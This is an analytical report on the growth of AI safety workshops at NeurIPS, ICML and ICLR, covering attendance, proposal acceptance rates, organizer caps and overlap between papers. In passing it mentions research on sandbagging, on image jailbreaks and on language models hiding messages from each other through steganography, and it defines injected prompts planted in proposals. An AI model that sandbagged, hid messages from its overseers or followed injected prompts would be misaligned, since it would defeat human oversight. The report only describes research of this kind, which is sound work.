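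The organizers had two hours for posters, so a visitor who wanted to see all 171 would have had 42 seconds for each. At Red Teaming GenAI, where NeurIPS lists 110 minutes for 38 papers, a visitor would have had almost three minutes per paper. At SoLaR the time per poster was about 100 seconds in both years, because 2024 had more posters but also a longer session.

#### Series that cannot be compared

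The other repeated series are less useful for measuring growth, and their submission totals would be weak evidence of it even if they became public. Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models had two editions, but at different conferences and with different page limits. The limit was four pages in 2024 and nine for technical papers in 2025, and a longer limit could attract more finished work or put off people with a small result. SoLaR moved to COLM for its third edition, so a change in its numbers could reflect the new audience as much as interest in the subject.

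### Reviewers and the rule at Pluralistic Alignment

The best sign that submissions grew after 2024 is from Pluralistic Alignment. Its first edition, at NeurIPS 2024, accepted at least 42 papers, according to NeurIPS. The organizers of the ICML edition on 11 July 2026 reported a "high volume of submissions" and so adopted ICML's reviewing policy, which required at least one author of each paper to agree to review for the workshop (ICML).

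The organizers also promised at least three reviewers per paper. If each paper brings one reviewer and needs three reviews, each reviewer gets three papers, the most that the NeurIPS chairs had thought reasonable in 2023. Under such a rule, the number of reviewers grows with the number of papers. But someone who writes four papers may serve only once, so the organizers would still need volunteers. They had two weeks between the deadline and the decisions.

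Earlier organizers had made gentler requests for reviewers. In 2024, the organizers of Red Teaming GenAI asked authors to "nominate a potential reviewer" by giving an email address, to help maintain review quality (NeurIPS). In 2025, the organizers of Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models advertised for reviewers and said experience was welcome but not necessary.

Authors are not always suitable reviewers. Many workshop authors are students with a first paper, and those at Pluralistic Alignment come from several disciplines. A philosopher may be unable to judge a new training algorithm, and an engineer may be unable to judge a philosopher's position paper. Organizers can match papers to reviewers carefully, but that takes time too. Requiring authors to review also makes casual submissions slightly more work, which organizers with too many papers may not mind.

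The organizers reported a "high volume" of submissions without giving a number or saying what they were comparing it with. They had probably received more than volunteers alone could review. This may be because pluralistic alignment had become more popular, because ICML draws a different crowd from NeurIPS, or because machine-learning researchers were writing more papers in general. The last explanation is quite plausible, since ICML already had such a policy for its main programme.

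### How many people came

#### Why there are few headcounts

Usually nobody counts the people at a workshop. Participants register for the conference or its workshop days, not for one workshop, and can walk into any room. Many hear one talk and leave, or come only for the posters, so a headcount could vary greatly during the day, and no single count would give the total number who came.

Remote viewing makes attendance harder to measure. The Red Teaming GenAI organizers planned to stream all presentations and take questions online, and NeurIPS posted recordings of many workshop talks. Organizers also have more reason to report high attendance than low attendance, so any published numbers probably overrepresent the better-attended workshops.

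#### Reported numbers

Krakovna, an organizer of the 2019 Safe ML workshop, gave a round figure of about 100 attendees. This is still one of the few attendance figures for a safety workshop at these conferences, and it dates from before most people had heard of language models.

*Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024), an account by the research organization FAR.AI, gives 129 participants for a gathering on 21 July 2024, just before ICML began, so at least that many people interested in alignment were in Vienna that week. The event had 11 invited speakers, including Stuart Russell and Jan Leike, and 12 lightning talks. It was separate from ICML and had its own list of participants, which let its organizers count them exactly. Five days later, Next Generation of AI Safety met in the same city, with at least 76 accepted papers but no published attendance.

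#### Rooms

The capacity of a room should give an upper limit on how many people were there at once, though more may have passed through during the day. The conferences published the rooms but not the number of seats:

- SoLaR had rooms R06 to R09 in New Orleans in 2023 and NeurIPS gave it Ballroom A in Vancouver in 2024.
- Safe Generative AI was in East Exhibition Hall A in Vancouver, and Red Teaming GenAI in West Meeting Room 301.
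- Next Generation of AI Safety was in Hall A1 of the Messe Wien, according to ICML (2024).
- Building Trust in LLMs and LLM Applications was in "Hall 4 #6" in Singapore (ICLR).
- ResponsibleFM was in a hotel function room, Don Alberto 1, in Mexico City.

A venue's brochure would not give a reliable upper limit on a workshop's attendance. "Hall 4 #6" looks like one section of a larger hall, and R06 to R09 look like four rooms opened into one. Conference staff divide such spaces differently each year and remove chairs to make room for poster boards, so the capacity of a whole hall could be several times too high a limit for the workshop inside it. In Vancouver, workshops with more papers did get larger types of room. The workshop with 171 papers had an exhibition hall, the one with 71 had a ballroom and the one with 38 had a meeting room. But the conference assigns rooms in advance, so they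 reflect how many people it expected, not how many came.

#### Estimates

The number of poster presenters gives a rough minimum for attendance. Someone normally has to stand beside each poster, so Safe Generative AI probably had at least 100 to 170 presenters, allowing for people with two posters and for authors who did not travel. By the same reasoning, the second SoLaR had perhaps 50 to 70. Counting every listed author would greatly overstate attendance, because the 28 papers that NeurIPS lists for the agents workshop have nearly 160 different authors, but only one per paper has to attend.

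Total conference attendance puts a rough ceiling on the size of the average workshop. NeurIPS 2024 drew well over 10,000 people to Vancouver, and Salim and colleagues scheduled its 56 workshops over two days, an average of 28 a day. If 10,000 people had each spent both days in workshop rooms, the average room would have held about 360 people, or about 535 if 15,000 had done so. The actual average must have been lower, because some people go home after the main conference and others spend much of the day outside the rooms.

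An average workshop at NeurIPS 2024 therefore probably had between several dozen and a few hundred people in the room at a time, though the safety workshops may have had more or fewer. Safe Generative AI opened with two famous speakers, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, so its morning audience may have been much larger than its audience for the talks by authors after lunch.

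## How does a proposal become a workshop, and why did more safety workshops get through?

Safety proposals compete with proposals on every other subject, and the chairs accept only as many workshops as the venue can hold. The three conferences had slightly fewer workshop places in 2024 than in 2023, so the additional safety workshops took places from other subjects. The most likely reason for the increase is that many more teams proposed safety workshops, although no conference has published its proposals by subject.

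### The proposal

The conferences set proposal deadlines five to seven months before the workshops. For 2026, the ICML deadline was 13 February for workshops in July, and the NeurIPS deadline was 6 June for workshops in December.

ICML limits workshop proposals to two pages, not counting the organizers' CVs. NeurIPS allows three pages on the workshop and two on the organizers, and its reviewers need not read beyond those limits. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, by Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, asked for a description of the topic, a list of speakers showing which had already agreed, an estimate of attendance, and an explanation of how the workshop would differ from similar recent ones. Teams also had to answer "Why now?" and say what might go wrong if the workshop did not take place, such as fragmentation of the field.

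If a workshop has met before, its organizers must tell the NeurIPS chairs how many submissions it received, how many papers it accepted and how many people came. The chairs therefore have many of the figures that organizers of safety workshops have rarely published.

The 2026 chairs also had to deal with proposals written with the help of language models. They warned that they might turn down any proposal with invented content or injected prompts, which are instructions planted in a text to influence an AI system that reads it. They barred their own reviewers from using language models, although the main conference was experimenting with letting reviewers use them for some papers.

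A team whose proposal is rejected can try another conference within months, because the deadlines are spread across the year. In the 2026 cycle, ICLR planned to announce its decisions on 1 December 2025, ICML took proposals until 13 February and promised decisions by 20 March, and NeurIPS took proposals until 6 June. The NeurIPS chairs of 2022 and 2023 both expected rejected teams to revise their proposals and submit them to other conferences.

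A team that applied to all three conferences with an average chance each time would have had about a 55% chance of getting in somewhere at that year's acceptance rates (30% at ICLR, 18% at ICML and 22% at NeurIPS). The chance is probably lower for a typical rejected team, since the next chairs may have the same objections. Because of resubmission, the three conferences' totals also count some teams two or three times.

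### Reviewers

NeurIPS relies on volunteers to review workshop proposals. For 2023, Lin and colleagues sent more than 300 invitations and recruited 127 reviewers, many of whom had organized NeurIPS workshops. Every proposal got at least three reviews. In 2024, Salim and colleagues sent more than 418 invitations and recruited 189 reviewers, and almost every proposal got at least two reviews. In 2026, NeurIPS had to invite 1,021 people to recruit 353 reviewers, and it again assigned at least two to each proposal. About 42% of the people invited in 2023 agreed to review, compared with 35% in 2026.

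When a proposal gets only two reviews, one unenthusiastic reviewer can greatly hurt its chances. The NeurIPS chairs say they do not simply add up the scores, so they can overrule such a reviewer.

ICLR asks more of each reviewer. Sui and colleagues had 96 reviewers, who wrote 512 reviews for the 2025 workshops, and ICLR had 74, who wrote 417 for 2026. In both years, reviewers averaged more than five reviews each, and every proposal received at least three.

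Under the conflict-of-interest rules at NeurIPS and ICLR, chairs cannot organize a workshop or give an invited talk at one, and reviewers cannot accept an invitation to speak at a workshop whose proposal they assessed. Neither chairs nor reviewers can help decide on a proposal whose organizers include someone from their own institution, which for a large company covers employees anywhere in the world. A few companies employ many of the specialists in language-model safety, so this rule probably keeps some well-informed reviewers from judging safety proposals.

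Teams used to learn little about why their proposals were rejected. In 2022 and 2023, the NeurIPS chairs sent each team only a short summary of the reviews. The 2024 chairs, Salim and colleagues, released the reviewers' comments, and ICLR released full reviews in 2025. NeurIPS went back to summaries in 2026.

### Chairs

The chairs read the reviews and then build a programme, so a proposal with excellent reviews can lose its place to a weaker one on a subject that the programme would otherwise lack. The NeurIPS chairs have aimed every year for a balance between research areas and between theory and applications. For ICLR 2024, Walcott-Bryant and colleagues started from the reviewers' rankings and then considered the mix of subjects and the organizers' and speakers' geography, gender, institutions and seniority. The ICLR 2025 chairs checked the top-ranked proposals against eight further criteria.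 They wanted research centres in the Asia-Pacific region to be well represented, because the conference was in Singapore.

ICML has moved from a committee to a pair of readers. The 2023 call from ICML names a review committee of 31 people in addition to the three chairs. In 2026 Neu and Paquette, the two workshop chairs, used no outside reviewers and chose among 247 proposals themselves. They worked in two rounds:

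1. One of them read each proposal and dropped it if it had any real shortcoming, such as unconfirmed speakers, an unworkable schedule, unclear roles for the organizers or a topic of little interest to people at ICML. About 70 proposals remained.
2. They grouped the survivors by topic, compared similar proposals side by side, read all of them again and settled the final list of 44 over several video calls.

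Neu and Paquette believed that all 70 would have made great workshops. They admitted that some of the final decisions were subjective and reflected "our personal taste as scientists". They also had to decide, case by case, whether to let an established team repeat its workshop or let a new team run one on the same topic.

Neu and Paquette's method gives each proposal fewer opinions than the NeurIPS system does, but it makes repetition much easier to see. A NeurIPS reviewer with two or three proposals can't know whether twenty others resemble them, so only the chairs can notice. Neu and Paquette's method also depends more on what two people know and like, and nobody is an expert in every subject on the 2026 list, which includes wireless networks and the philosophy of trust.

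### Rooms

The number of workshops a conference can accept depends mainly on its venue. ICLR's workshop programme doubled in 2025 because the conference added a second workshop day and kept 20 workshops per day.

NeurIPS 2026 had room for more workshops because it spread over three cities. Zamzmi and colleagues told teams in advance that Paris and Atlanta could each host 9 to 13 workshops a day, and Sydney considerably more. Over two days, that would allow 18 to 26 workshops each in Paris and Atlanta. Atlanta got 26, Paris 28 and Sydney 48.

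Attendance influences the number of workshops less than one might expect. NeurIPS attendance rose 28%, from 15,390 in 2022 to 19,756 in 2024 (NeurIPS, 2025), while the number of workshops fell from 63 to 56. Part of that fall is due to the end of the separate online day, which had held 15 workshops in 2022 and needed no rooms.

### Proposals and acceptances

Most of these figures come from the chairs' own announcements. A dash means that the conference has not published a number.

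| Conference | Year | Proposals | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 2022 | 106 | 63 | 59% |
| NeurIPS | 2023 | 167 | 58 | 35% |
| NeurIPS | 2024 | 204 | 56 | 27% |
| NeurIPS | 2025 | – | 63 | – |
| NeurIPS | 2026 | 454 | 102 | 22% |
| ICML | 2023 | – | 30 | – |
| ICML | 2024 | – | 30 | – |
| ICML | 2025 | about 150 | 33 | about 22% |
| ICML | 2026 | 247 | 44 | 18% |
| ICLR | 2023 | 51 | 26 | 51% |
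| ICLR | 2024 | 103 | 20 | 19% |
| ICLR | 2025 | 122 | 40 | 33% |
| ICLR | 2026 | 135 | 40 | 30% |

The 2026 figures for NeurIPS and ICLR count only valid proposals, leaving out 23 invalid ones at NeurIPS and 16 at ICLR. The totals for earlier years may include some invalid proposals, which would make those years' acceptance rates slightly too low. Of the 63 workshops at NeurIPS 2025, 55 were in San Diego and eight were in Mexico City.

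Proposal counts are missing for ICML 2023, ICML 2024 and NeurIPS 2025. ICML's 2025 chairs wrote only that proposals had "increased profoundly" in recent years, so the 2023 and 2024 counts were presumably well below 150. For NeurIPS 2025, the only evidence is that the 2026 chairs called their 477 submissions a significant increase over the year before.

Workshop proposals nearly doubled at NeurIPS between 2022 and 2024, and doubled at ICLR between 2023 and 2024. The number of places did not grow, so the acceptance rate at NeurIPS fell by about half in two years. ICLR's rate recovered in 2025, when it added the second day. The number of safety workshops rose while it was becoming much harder to get any workshop accepted.

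### Places and share

The number of safety workshops depends on two things:

safety workshops = places × safety's share of places

The last column below gives the number of core safety workshops there would have been if their share of places had stayed the same as the year before and only the number of places had changed. The difference between that number and the actual one is due to the change in share.

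| Conference and years | Places | Core workshops | Core workshops if the share had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2023 to 2024 | 58 to 56 | 1 to 6 | 1.0 |
| ICML, 2023 to 2024 | 30 to 30 | 0 to 3 | 0 |
| ICLR, 2023 to 2024 | 26 to 20 | 1 to 2 | 0.8 |
| All three, 2023 to 2024 | 114 to 106 | 2 to 11 | 1.9 |
| ICML, 2024 to 2025 | 30 to 33 | 3 to 3 | 3.3 |
| ICLR, 2024 to 2025 | 20 to 40 | 2 to 2 | 4.0 |
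| All three, 2024 to 2026 | 106 to 186 | 11 to 8 | 19.3 |

The whole rise in safety workshops between 2023 and 2024 came from their larger share of workshop places. At ICLR in 2025, the number of places doubled, but the number of core safety workshops stayed at two instead of rising to four. At the 2024 share, the 2026 programmes would have included about 19 safety workshops. They included eight, though counting more of the agent workshops as safety would narrow the gap.

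Safety's share of places can itself rise for two reasons. Teams may send in more safety proposals relative to everything else, or chairs may accept safety proposals at a higher rate than others:

safety's share of places = safety's share of proposals × (acceptance rate of safety proposals ÷ acceptance rate of all proposals)

Without proposal counts by subject, nobody outside the conferences can calculate how many safety workshops were proposed or what share were accepted. If safety proposals were accepted at the average rate, NeurIPS would have received roughly three in 2023, when it accepted one and the overall rate was 35%, and roughly 22 in 2024, when it accepted six and the rate was 27%.

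Luck could explain some of that difference, but probably not all of it. If each safety proposal had an average chance of acceptance, there would be less than a 5% chance that no more than one of twelve or more proposals would succeed in 2023, or that six of only ten would succeed in 2024. So probably either the number of safety proposals grew or the chairs became keener on them.

### Did language models bring safety with them?

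The simplest explanation is that research on language models grew and safety research grew with it. The chairs' remarks on crowded areas show how quickly interest shifted. In 2022, Sedghi and colleagues singled out the many strong proposals on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. In 2023 and 2024, the NeurIPS chairs singled out large language models instead, and in 2024 they added that they could not accept all the strong proposals on them.

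The accepted workshop titles changed too. At NeurIPS 2022, two of the 63 titles contain "generative", "foundation model" or "language model", or an abbreviation of one of these, compared with 11 of 58 in 2023 and 18 of 56 in 2024.

That growth accounts for little of the increase in safety workshops, however, because safety also became more prominent within language-model research. In 2023, one of the 11 titles belonged to a core safety workshop, SoLaR. At the same share, the 18 titles in 2024 would have included one or two core workshops. They included four, and two more core workshops that year, on pluralistic alignment and agents, had none of these words in their titles.

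Timing may explain why there were so few safety workshops in 2023. ICML's deadline for proposals that year was 16 February, eleven weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Few teams could have chosen a safety problem, found organizers and confirmed speakers by then. NeurIPS teams had six months, but much of the research for a workshop on, say, automated red teaming did not yet exist. By the 2024 deadlines, people had been using and attacking chatbots for more than a year.

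### Were there more safety researchers?

More researchers were working on safety, which would naturally lead to more proposals. Core NeurIPS workshops accepted about six times as many different papers in 2024 as in 2023. SoLaR, Pluralistic Alignment and the agents workshop listed 27 organizers between them in 2024, so plenty of people were willing to organize workshops.

The number of papers overstates the growth, though, since some authors would otherwise have submitted to workshops on other subjects. General growth in the field cannot be the main cause either, because attendance between 2023 and 2024 rose by only 21% at NeurIPS and 15% at ICML, from 7,921 to 9,095 (ICML, 2024).

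### New problems and narrower topics

Agents were a new subject for organizers, and two of the eleven core workshops of 2024 had "agents" in their titles. Most of the others, including many new workshops, were about problems that researchers already knew. Red teaming was common practice at the large laboratories by 2023, and DeepMind's work on group agreement dated from 2022.

The selection rules encourage specific proposals on new topics. Chairs at all three conferences look for emerging topics or for "points of difference" from earlier workshops, and NeurIPS chairs have complained for years that proposals are too broad. In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2025*, Gomez Rodriguez, Fung and Papamarkou wrote that they had seen many proposals that were too broad and only a few that were too narrow. They also wrote that when several strong proposals overlapped, they might accept one or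 two.

A limit of one or two workshops per topic still leaves room for more safety workshops, because safety can count as several topics. A second general safety workshop competes directly with SoLaR, but the chairs can treat a workshop on red teaming or the values of minorities as a different topic and accept it alongside SoLaR. The NeurIPS 2024 programme, with two general safety workshops and four on particular problems, fits this account quite well. The account would also explain why safety organizers have since tended to split their subject into smaller ones.

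### How chairs' wish for balance helped and then hurt

The chairs' wish for a balanced programme probably helped safety workshops at first. The NeurIPS chairs of 2023 and 2024 wanted both established and emerging topics, and a 2024 programme of 56 workshops with nothing on chatbot safety would have looked out of date. But balance alone would not have required six safety workshops, so the chairs must also have had a good number of strong proposals.

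Proposals on a crowded subject are harder to get accepted. In 2025, ICML advised teams that "AI Safety" would not set a proposal apart, advice that is absent from its 2023 and 2024 calls. Natalie Schluter and Andrew Gordon Wilson were chairs in both 2024 and 2025, so they had read the 2024 proposals before they helped write the new advice, and they presumably chose the example because they had seen many like it. This is the best evidence that the number of safety proposals had risen by early 2024. ICML also warned teams in 2025 that several proposals on very similar themes often received high scores, and that many of these would have to be rejected. The chairs repeated the "AI Safety" example in 2026.

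#### What happened to agent proposals at ICML 2026

ICML 2026 is the only case in which outsiders can estimate how proposals on a crowded subject fare. Neu and Paquette reported that at least 60 of the 247 proposals had some variation of "agentic AI" in the title. Many of these overlapped in scope, aims and even invited speakers, and the chairs accepted only a handful to leave space for other topics.

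Eight of the 44 accepted titles contain "agent", "agents" or "agentic", so at most 13% of such proposals were accepted, compared with at least 19% of all the others. The difference would be larger if the chairs' definition of "agentic AI" excluded some titles that contain "agent", since only three of the accepted titles contain "agentic".

So a team proposing a workshop on agents had at most about two-thirds of the chance that other teams had. Neu and Paquette gave overlap as the reason, and described nearly all the submissions as very high quality. The agent proposals may still have been worse on average, because a fashionable subject attracts hurried ones.

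If chairs treat safety proposals in the same way, safety's share of places will stay well below its share of proposals, which would fit the flat numbers at ICML and ICLR in 2025. Some teams that would once have proposed a safety workshop may also now propose one on agents or evaluation, where safety is one subject among several. The many adjacent workshops in 2026 are some evidence of this. The programmes alone cannot show how much each of these matters.

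### Rules against repetition

As proposals multiplied, the same organizers and speakers began to appear in many of them. In 2023 ICLR's chairs, Walcott-Bryant and colleagues, tried to avoid very similar workshops to attract a varied audience. In 2025 its chairs, Sui and colleagues, also checked that the same speakers and organizers did not appear too often across the programme. ICML's chairs warned that year against inviting the "usual suspects", popular speakers whose work has little to do with the topic, but they set no limits.

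Limits followed within a year. Araujo, Dieng and colleagues, in *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals*, set theirs for an October 2025 deadline, ahead of the other two conferences. For 2026 the rules were:

| Rule | ICLR 2026 | ICML 2026 | NeurIPS 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most organizers per proposal | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Most proposals per organizer | 2 | No limit, but teams must disclose others | 2 |
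| Most proposals per invited speaker | 2 | No limit | No limit |
| Workshops accepted on overlapping topics | 1 | Chairs decide | 1 or 2 |

The NeurIPS cap on workshop organizers began as advice. In 2025, Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues wrote that they could not see why a workshop would need more than five or six organizers. A year later, the chairs refused proposals with more than eight and threatened to reject the proposals of anyone listed on more than two. There were five violations among 477 submissions.

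NeurIPS has no cap on speakers, but its chairs say that nobody should give the same talk at several workshops. ICLR is the strictest about overlapping proposals. If several strong teams propose similar workshops, the chairs choose one and may offer to put the rejected teams in touch with the winning team, which can decide whether to combine proposals.

ICLR's 2027 *Call for Workshops* now counts advisers and student volunteers towards the limit of eight organizers, whereas ICML allows extra volunteers. It also requires teams to give the OpenReview identifier of each invited speaker and panelist, so that chairs can search for the same person across proposals. Previously, chairs had to notice repeated names themselves.

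The 2027 chairs also asked each team to nominate at least one mid-career or senior researcher from outside the team to review proposals. ICLR had 74 reviewers for 135 valid proposals in 2026, so one nominee from each team could nearly triple the pool. The NeurIPS chairs of 2022 asked each team to offer one or more of its own organizers as reviewers, but did not need many of them. They already had a large pool of experienced reviewers for their 106 proposals. Nominees may be harsh about rivals of the team that suggested them, though the chairs can compare several reviews of the same proposal.

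#### What the limits would change for safety

Several earlier safety workshops would have broken the new cap of eight organizers. Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment had fifteen, the second editions of SoLaR and of Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models had twelve each, and Pluralistic Alignment at NeurIPS 2024 had nine. ICML's chairs complained of proposals with one or two active organizers and a dozen in peripheral roles, but a workshop that tries to bring together different communities has a better reason than most for a large team. SoLaR's organizers wanted technical researchers, ethicists and policy specialists, and the cap leaves room for only two or three of each.

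The caps do less to prevent crowded topics. If 60 proposals on agents had eight organizers each, 240 people could fill the 480 places without anyone joining more than two proposals. The cap would not make the proposals less alike. ICLR's cap on speakers affects content more, since 60 proposals with six invited speakers each would need at least 180 different people. Teams could not all invite the same few, and some would have to look for speakers who know the particular problem.

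Each conference applies its limits separately, so a person can be on two proposals at ICLR in October, two at ICML in February and two at NeurIPS in June, for a total of six in one cycle (more if ICML's chairs tolerate it). A successful team can also take its workshop from one conference to the next, as the Agents in the Wild team did in 2026. Neither ICML nor NeurIPS forbids this, but both ask how a proposed workshop differs from similar ones elsewhere, and the NeurIPS chairs also ask whether anyone on the team has submitted a related proposal to another venue.

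## How much did the workshops overlap?

The six core workshops at NeurIPS 2024 asked for papers on similar subjects, but only about 8% of their papers appeared at more than one, and only two people helped organize two of the workshops. Three of the workshops ran at the same time on 14 December and the other three at the same time on 15 December, so nobody could attend more than two in full.

### Subjects

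NeurIPS does not divide subjects between similar workshops. Salim and colleagues let each team advertise its own call for papers. To compare the calls, the overlap between two workshops can be measured as:

subjects named by both teams ÷ subjects named by either team

The subjects come from the calls for papers of SoLaR and Safe Generative AI, the Red Teaming GenAI website, and the call and home page of NeurIPS's *Workshop on Responsibly Building the Next Generation of Multimodal Foundational Models* (2024). For Pluralistic Alignment, they come from the longer list that its organizers published for ICML in 2026, so its scores are less certain. The agents workshop is not in this comparison because its description in the NeurIPS programme is a paragraph about one kind of system, without a list of subjects.

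The organizers' wording varies, so the subjects had to be grouped. This produced 20 subjects, of which 14 came up at more than one workshop:

| Subject | SoLaR | Pluralistic Alignment | Multimodal | Safe Generative AI | Red Teaming GenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks and security | yes | | yes | yes | yes |
| Privacy | yes | yes | | yes | yes |
| Bias and fairness | yes | | yes | yes | yes |
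| Evaluation and auditing | yes | yes | | yes | yes |
| Ethics and effects on society | yes | yes | yes | yes | |
| Robustness and reliability | yes | | yes | yes | |
| Harmful content | | | yes | yes | yes |
| False or overconfident answers | | | yes | yes | yes |
| Alignment with human values | yes | yes | | | yes |
| Law, policy and guidelines | yes | yes | yes | | |
| Copyright and memorization | | | yes | | yes |
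| Images, sound and other media | yes | | yes | | |
| Training methods and data | | yes | yes | | |
| Uses for social good | yes | yes | | | |

The other six subjects each came up at one workshop: interpretability (SoLaR), safe exploration (Safe Generative AI), unlearning (Red Teaming GenAI), efficiency (the multimodal workshop), and human–AI interaction and ways of reaching consensus (both Pluralistic Alignment).

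#### One pair in full

Safe Generative AI and Red Teaming GenAI had nine subjects each and shared six: attacks, privacy, bias, harmful content, false or overconfident answers, and evaluation. Only the Safe Generative AI team named robustness, ethics and safe exploration, and only the Red Teaming GenAI team named alignment with human values, copyright and unlearning. That makes 12 subjects in all, so the overlap is 6 ÷ 12, or 50%.

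The same calculation for every pair gives:

| Pair | Shared subjects | Subjects named by either | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Generative AI and Red Teaming GenAI | 6 | 12 | 50% |
| SoLaR and Safe Generative AI | 6 | 14 | 43% |
| SoLaR and Pluralistic Alignment | 6 | 14 | 43% |
| Multimodal and Safe Generative AI | 6 | 14 | 43% |
| SoLaR and multimodal | 6 | 16 | 38% |
| SoLaR and Red Teaming GenAI | 5 | 15 | 33% |
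| Multimodal and Red Teaming GenAI | 5 | 15 | 33% |
| Pluralistic Alignment and Safe Generative AI | 3 | 15 | 20% |
| Pluralistic Alignment and Red Teaming GenAI | 3 | 15 | 20% |
| Multimodal and Pluralistic Alignment | 3 | 17 | 18% |

The average overlap is 34%. SoLaR shared at least a third of its subjects with each of the others, as one would expect of a workshop meant to bring several communities together. Pluralistic Alignment had little in common with any workshop except SoLaR.

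#### How grouping changes the scores

These percentages depend heavily on how narrowly the subjects are defined. The Safe Generative AI organizers asked about overconfidence in generated content, and the Red Teaming GenAI organizers about untruthful content. These are one subject in the table. If they were counted separately, the two workshops would share five of 13 subjects, and the overlap would fall from 50% to 38%.

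Grouping the subjects more broadly raises the overlap. If the 20 subjects are reduced to a few headings, such as security and data, bad output, reliability, evaluation, and values and society, the two workshops share four headings out of five, or 80%. The overlap between Pluralistic Alignment and Safe Generative AI also rises, from 20% to 50%. The first pair still overlaps more than the second, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

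The scores are also based on the topics organizers invited, which don't always match the papers they received. Organizers have good reason to list many topics, since researchers are more likely to submit if they see their own topic listed.

### Papers

The accepted papers are better evidence. The programmes of SoLaR, Red Teaming GenAI and Safe Generative AI list titles and authors. Those of NeurIPS's *Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents*, the multimodal workshop and Pluralistic Alignment list only authors, so for these three a paper counts as shared if the same group had a paper at another workshop. This could occasionally produce a false match, because a team can write two different papers. Two doubtful matches are left out.

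By this count, the six workshops had about 345 different papers, and 28 of them (8%) appeared at more than one workshop. Of those 28, 24 appeared at two workshops, two at three and two at four.

| Workshop | Papers counted | Also at another of the six | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Red Teaming GenAI | 38 | 11 | 29% |
| SoLaR | 71 | 18 | 25% |
| Multimodal | 28 | 5 | 18% |
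| Safe Generative AI | 171 | 16 | 9% |
| Pluralistic Alignment | 42 | 1 | 2% |

SoLaR and the agents workshop shared ten papers, more than any other pair. Over a third of the papers at the agents workshop had also been at SoLaR the day before. The shared papers included two by Lisa Soder, Connor Dunlop and colleagues on who is liable for what agents do, and two on sandbagging. Comparing the workshops' descriptions would not have revealed this overlap, because the agents workshop's description barely mentions any of SoLaR's subjects.

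The workshops overlapped more in subjects than in papers. SoLaR and Safe Generative AI had 43% of their subjects in common but only 3% of their papers (8 of 234). SoLaR and Pluralistic Alignment also had 43% of their subjects in common but shared only one paper. Safe Generative AI and Red Teaming GenAI shared six papers. A subject such as bias can cover hundreds of papers, and most authors sent theirs to only one workshop.

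The count treats closely related papers as separate. For example, Julius Broomfield, Kellin Pelrine and colleagues had a paper at Red Teaming GenAI, and apparently also at the multimodal workshop, on attacks that spread a harmful request over several images. Nearly the same team had a paper on a wider class of safety failures at Safe Generative AI, which was held on the same Sunday as Red Teaming GenAI.

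#### Papers that appeared three or four times

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, the 16-author study that tried to make images that would jailbreak many models, appeared at four of the six workshops. It was presented as a talk at SoLaR, the multimodal workshop and Red Teaming GenAI, and it is also on the agents workshop's list.

The other paper at four workshops is by Yohan Mathew and colleagues, on whether language models can learn to hide messages to each other in ordinary text, a practice called steganography. It had a different title each time:

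- *Emergence of Steganography Between Large Language Models* at SoLaR
- *Steganography in Large Language Models* at Red Teaming GenAI
- *Hidden in Plain Text* at Safe Generative AI, with one more author

The agents workshop's list includes an entry with the same six authors as the SoLaR version but no title. Search tools that match titles would treat these as separate papers.

PAL, the method for learning differing preferences, appeared at SoLaR and Pluralistic Alignment. Chen and colleagues also presented it at Adaptive Foundation Models, a workshop on models that keep learning and adjust to their users, which is not counted here as a safety workshop. All three workshops met on 14 December. The 8% covers only repeats within the six workshops, so it leaves out PAL's third appearance. The share would be higher if it included the nine adjacent workshops and the rest of the NeurIPS programme.

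### Rules on submitting a paper twice

The organizers' rules were mostly about conferences and journals, with little about other workshops. The SoLaR organizers accepted scientific papers that were also under review for the NeurIPS main conference or ICLR, as long as they had not already appeared in formal proceedings. Policy and philosophy papers could already have been published outside the main machine-learning venues. When SoLaR moved to COLM in 2025, the organizers kept the same rules and list of topics, and allowed papers under review at COLM or NeurIPS.

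The Safe Generative AI organizers also allowed submissions that were under review elsewhere, but not work "previously published or accepted for publication at any venue". This rule applied until reviewing ended. A strict reading could have excluded papers accepted by SoLaR, since both workshops planned to announce decisions on 9 October. But SoLaR had no formal proceedings, so its acceptances probably did not count as "for publication". Eight papers appeared at both workshops, so the organizers either read the rule this way or did not check.

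Elsewhere at NeurIPS, the organizers of Intrinsically Motivated Open-ended Learning, a workshop on how people and machines set their own learning goals, accepted short versions of papers under review at conferences but discouraged authors from submitting to several NeurIPS workshops. They did not ban the practice, and a ban would be hard to enforce because organizers normally cannot see what authors have sent to other workshops.

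#### Why authors submitted twice

Submitting the same paper to more than one workshop took little extra work, because SoLaR, Safe Generative AI and Red Teaming GenAI all accepted the NeurIPS template and a paper of four or five pages fitted all three page limits.

The dates also encouraged double submission. SoLaR's deadline was 14 September and Safe Generative AI's was 2 October, a week before SoLaR announced its decisions, so authors could not wait to hear from SoLaR before submitting to Safe Generative AI. If each workshop accepted three-quarters of its submissions, as some comparable workshops did, and the decisions were independent, submitting to both would have given an author a 94% chance of at least one acceptance and a 56% chance of two. Many authors who submitted twice as insurance would have ended up with two posters. They could have withdrawn one, but presenting a second poster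 takes little extra work.

### Organizers and speakers

The six teams had 49 places for organizers, and 47 different people filled them. Maarten Sap helped organize both SoLaR and Pluralistic Alignment, which met on the same day. Bo Li is listed for both Red Teaming GenAI and the agents workshop, which also met on the same day. (The name is common, but the two workshops are so close in subject that it is probably the same person.)

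Three more people had a role at two of the workshops:

- Yoshua Bengio was on SoLaR's panel on Saturday, and helped organize Safe Generative AI and gave its opening remarks on Sunday.
- Dawn Song helped organize the agents workshop and spoke at Safe Generative AI while the agents workshop was in progress.
- David Krueger helped organize SoLaR and was an invited speaker at the agents workshop, according to NeurIPS.

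The programmes of SoLaR, Safe Generative AI and Red Teaming GenAI list all their invited speakers. Across the three workshops, 16 different people gave the 16 invited talks, counting Bengio's opening remarks. The complaint that the same popular speakers appear everywhere might still apply to NeurIPS as a whole.

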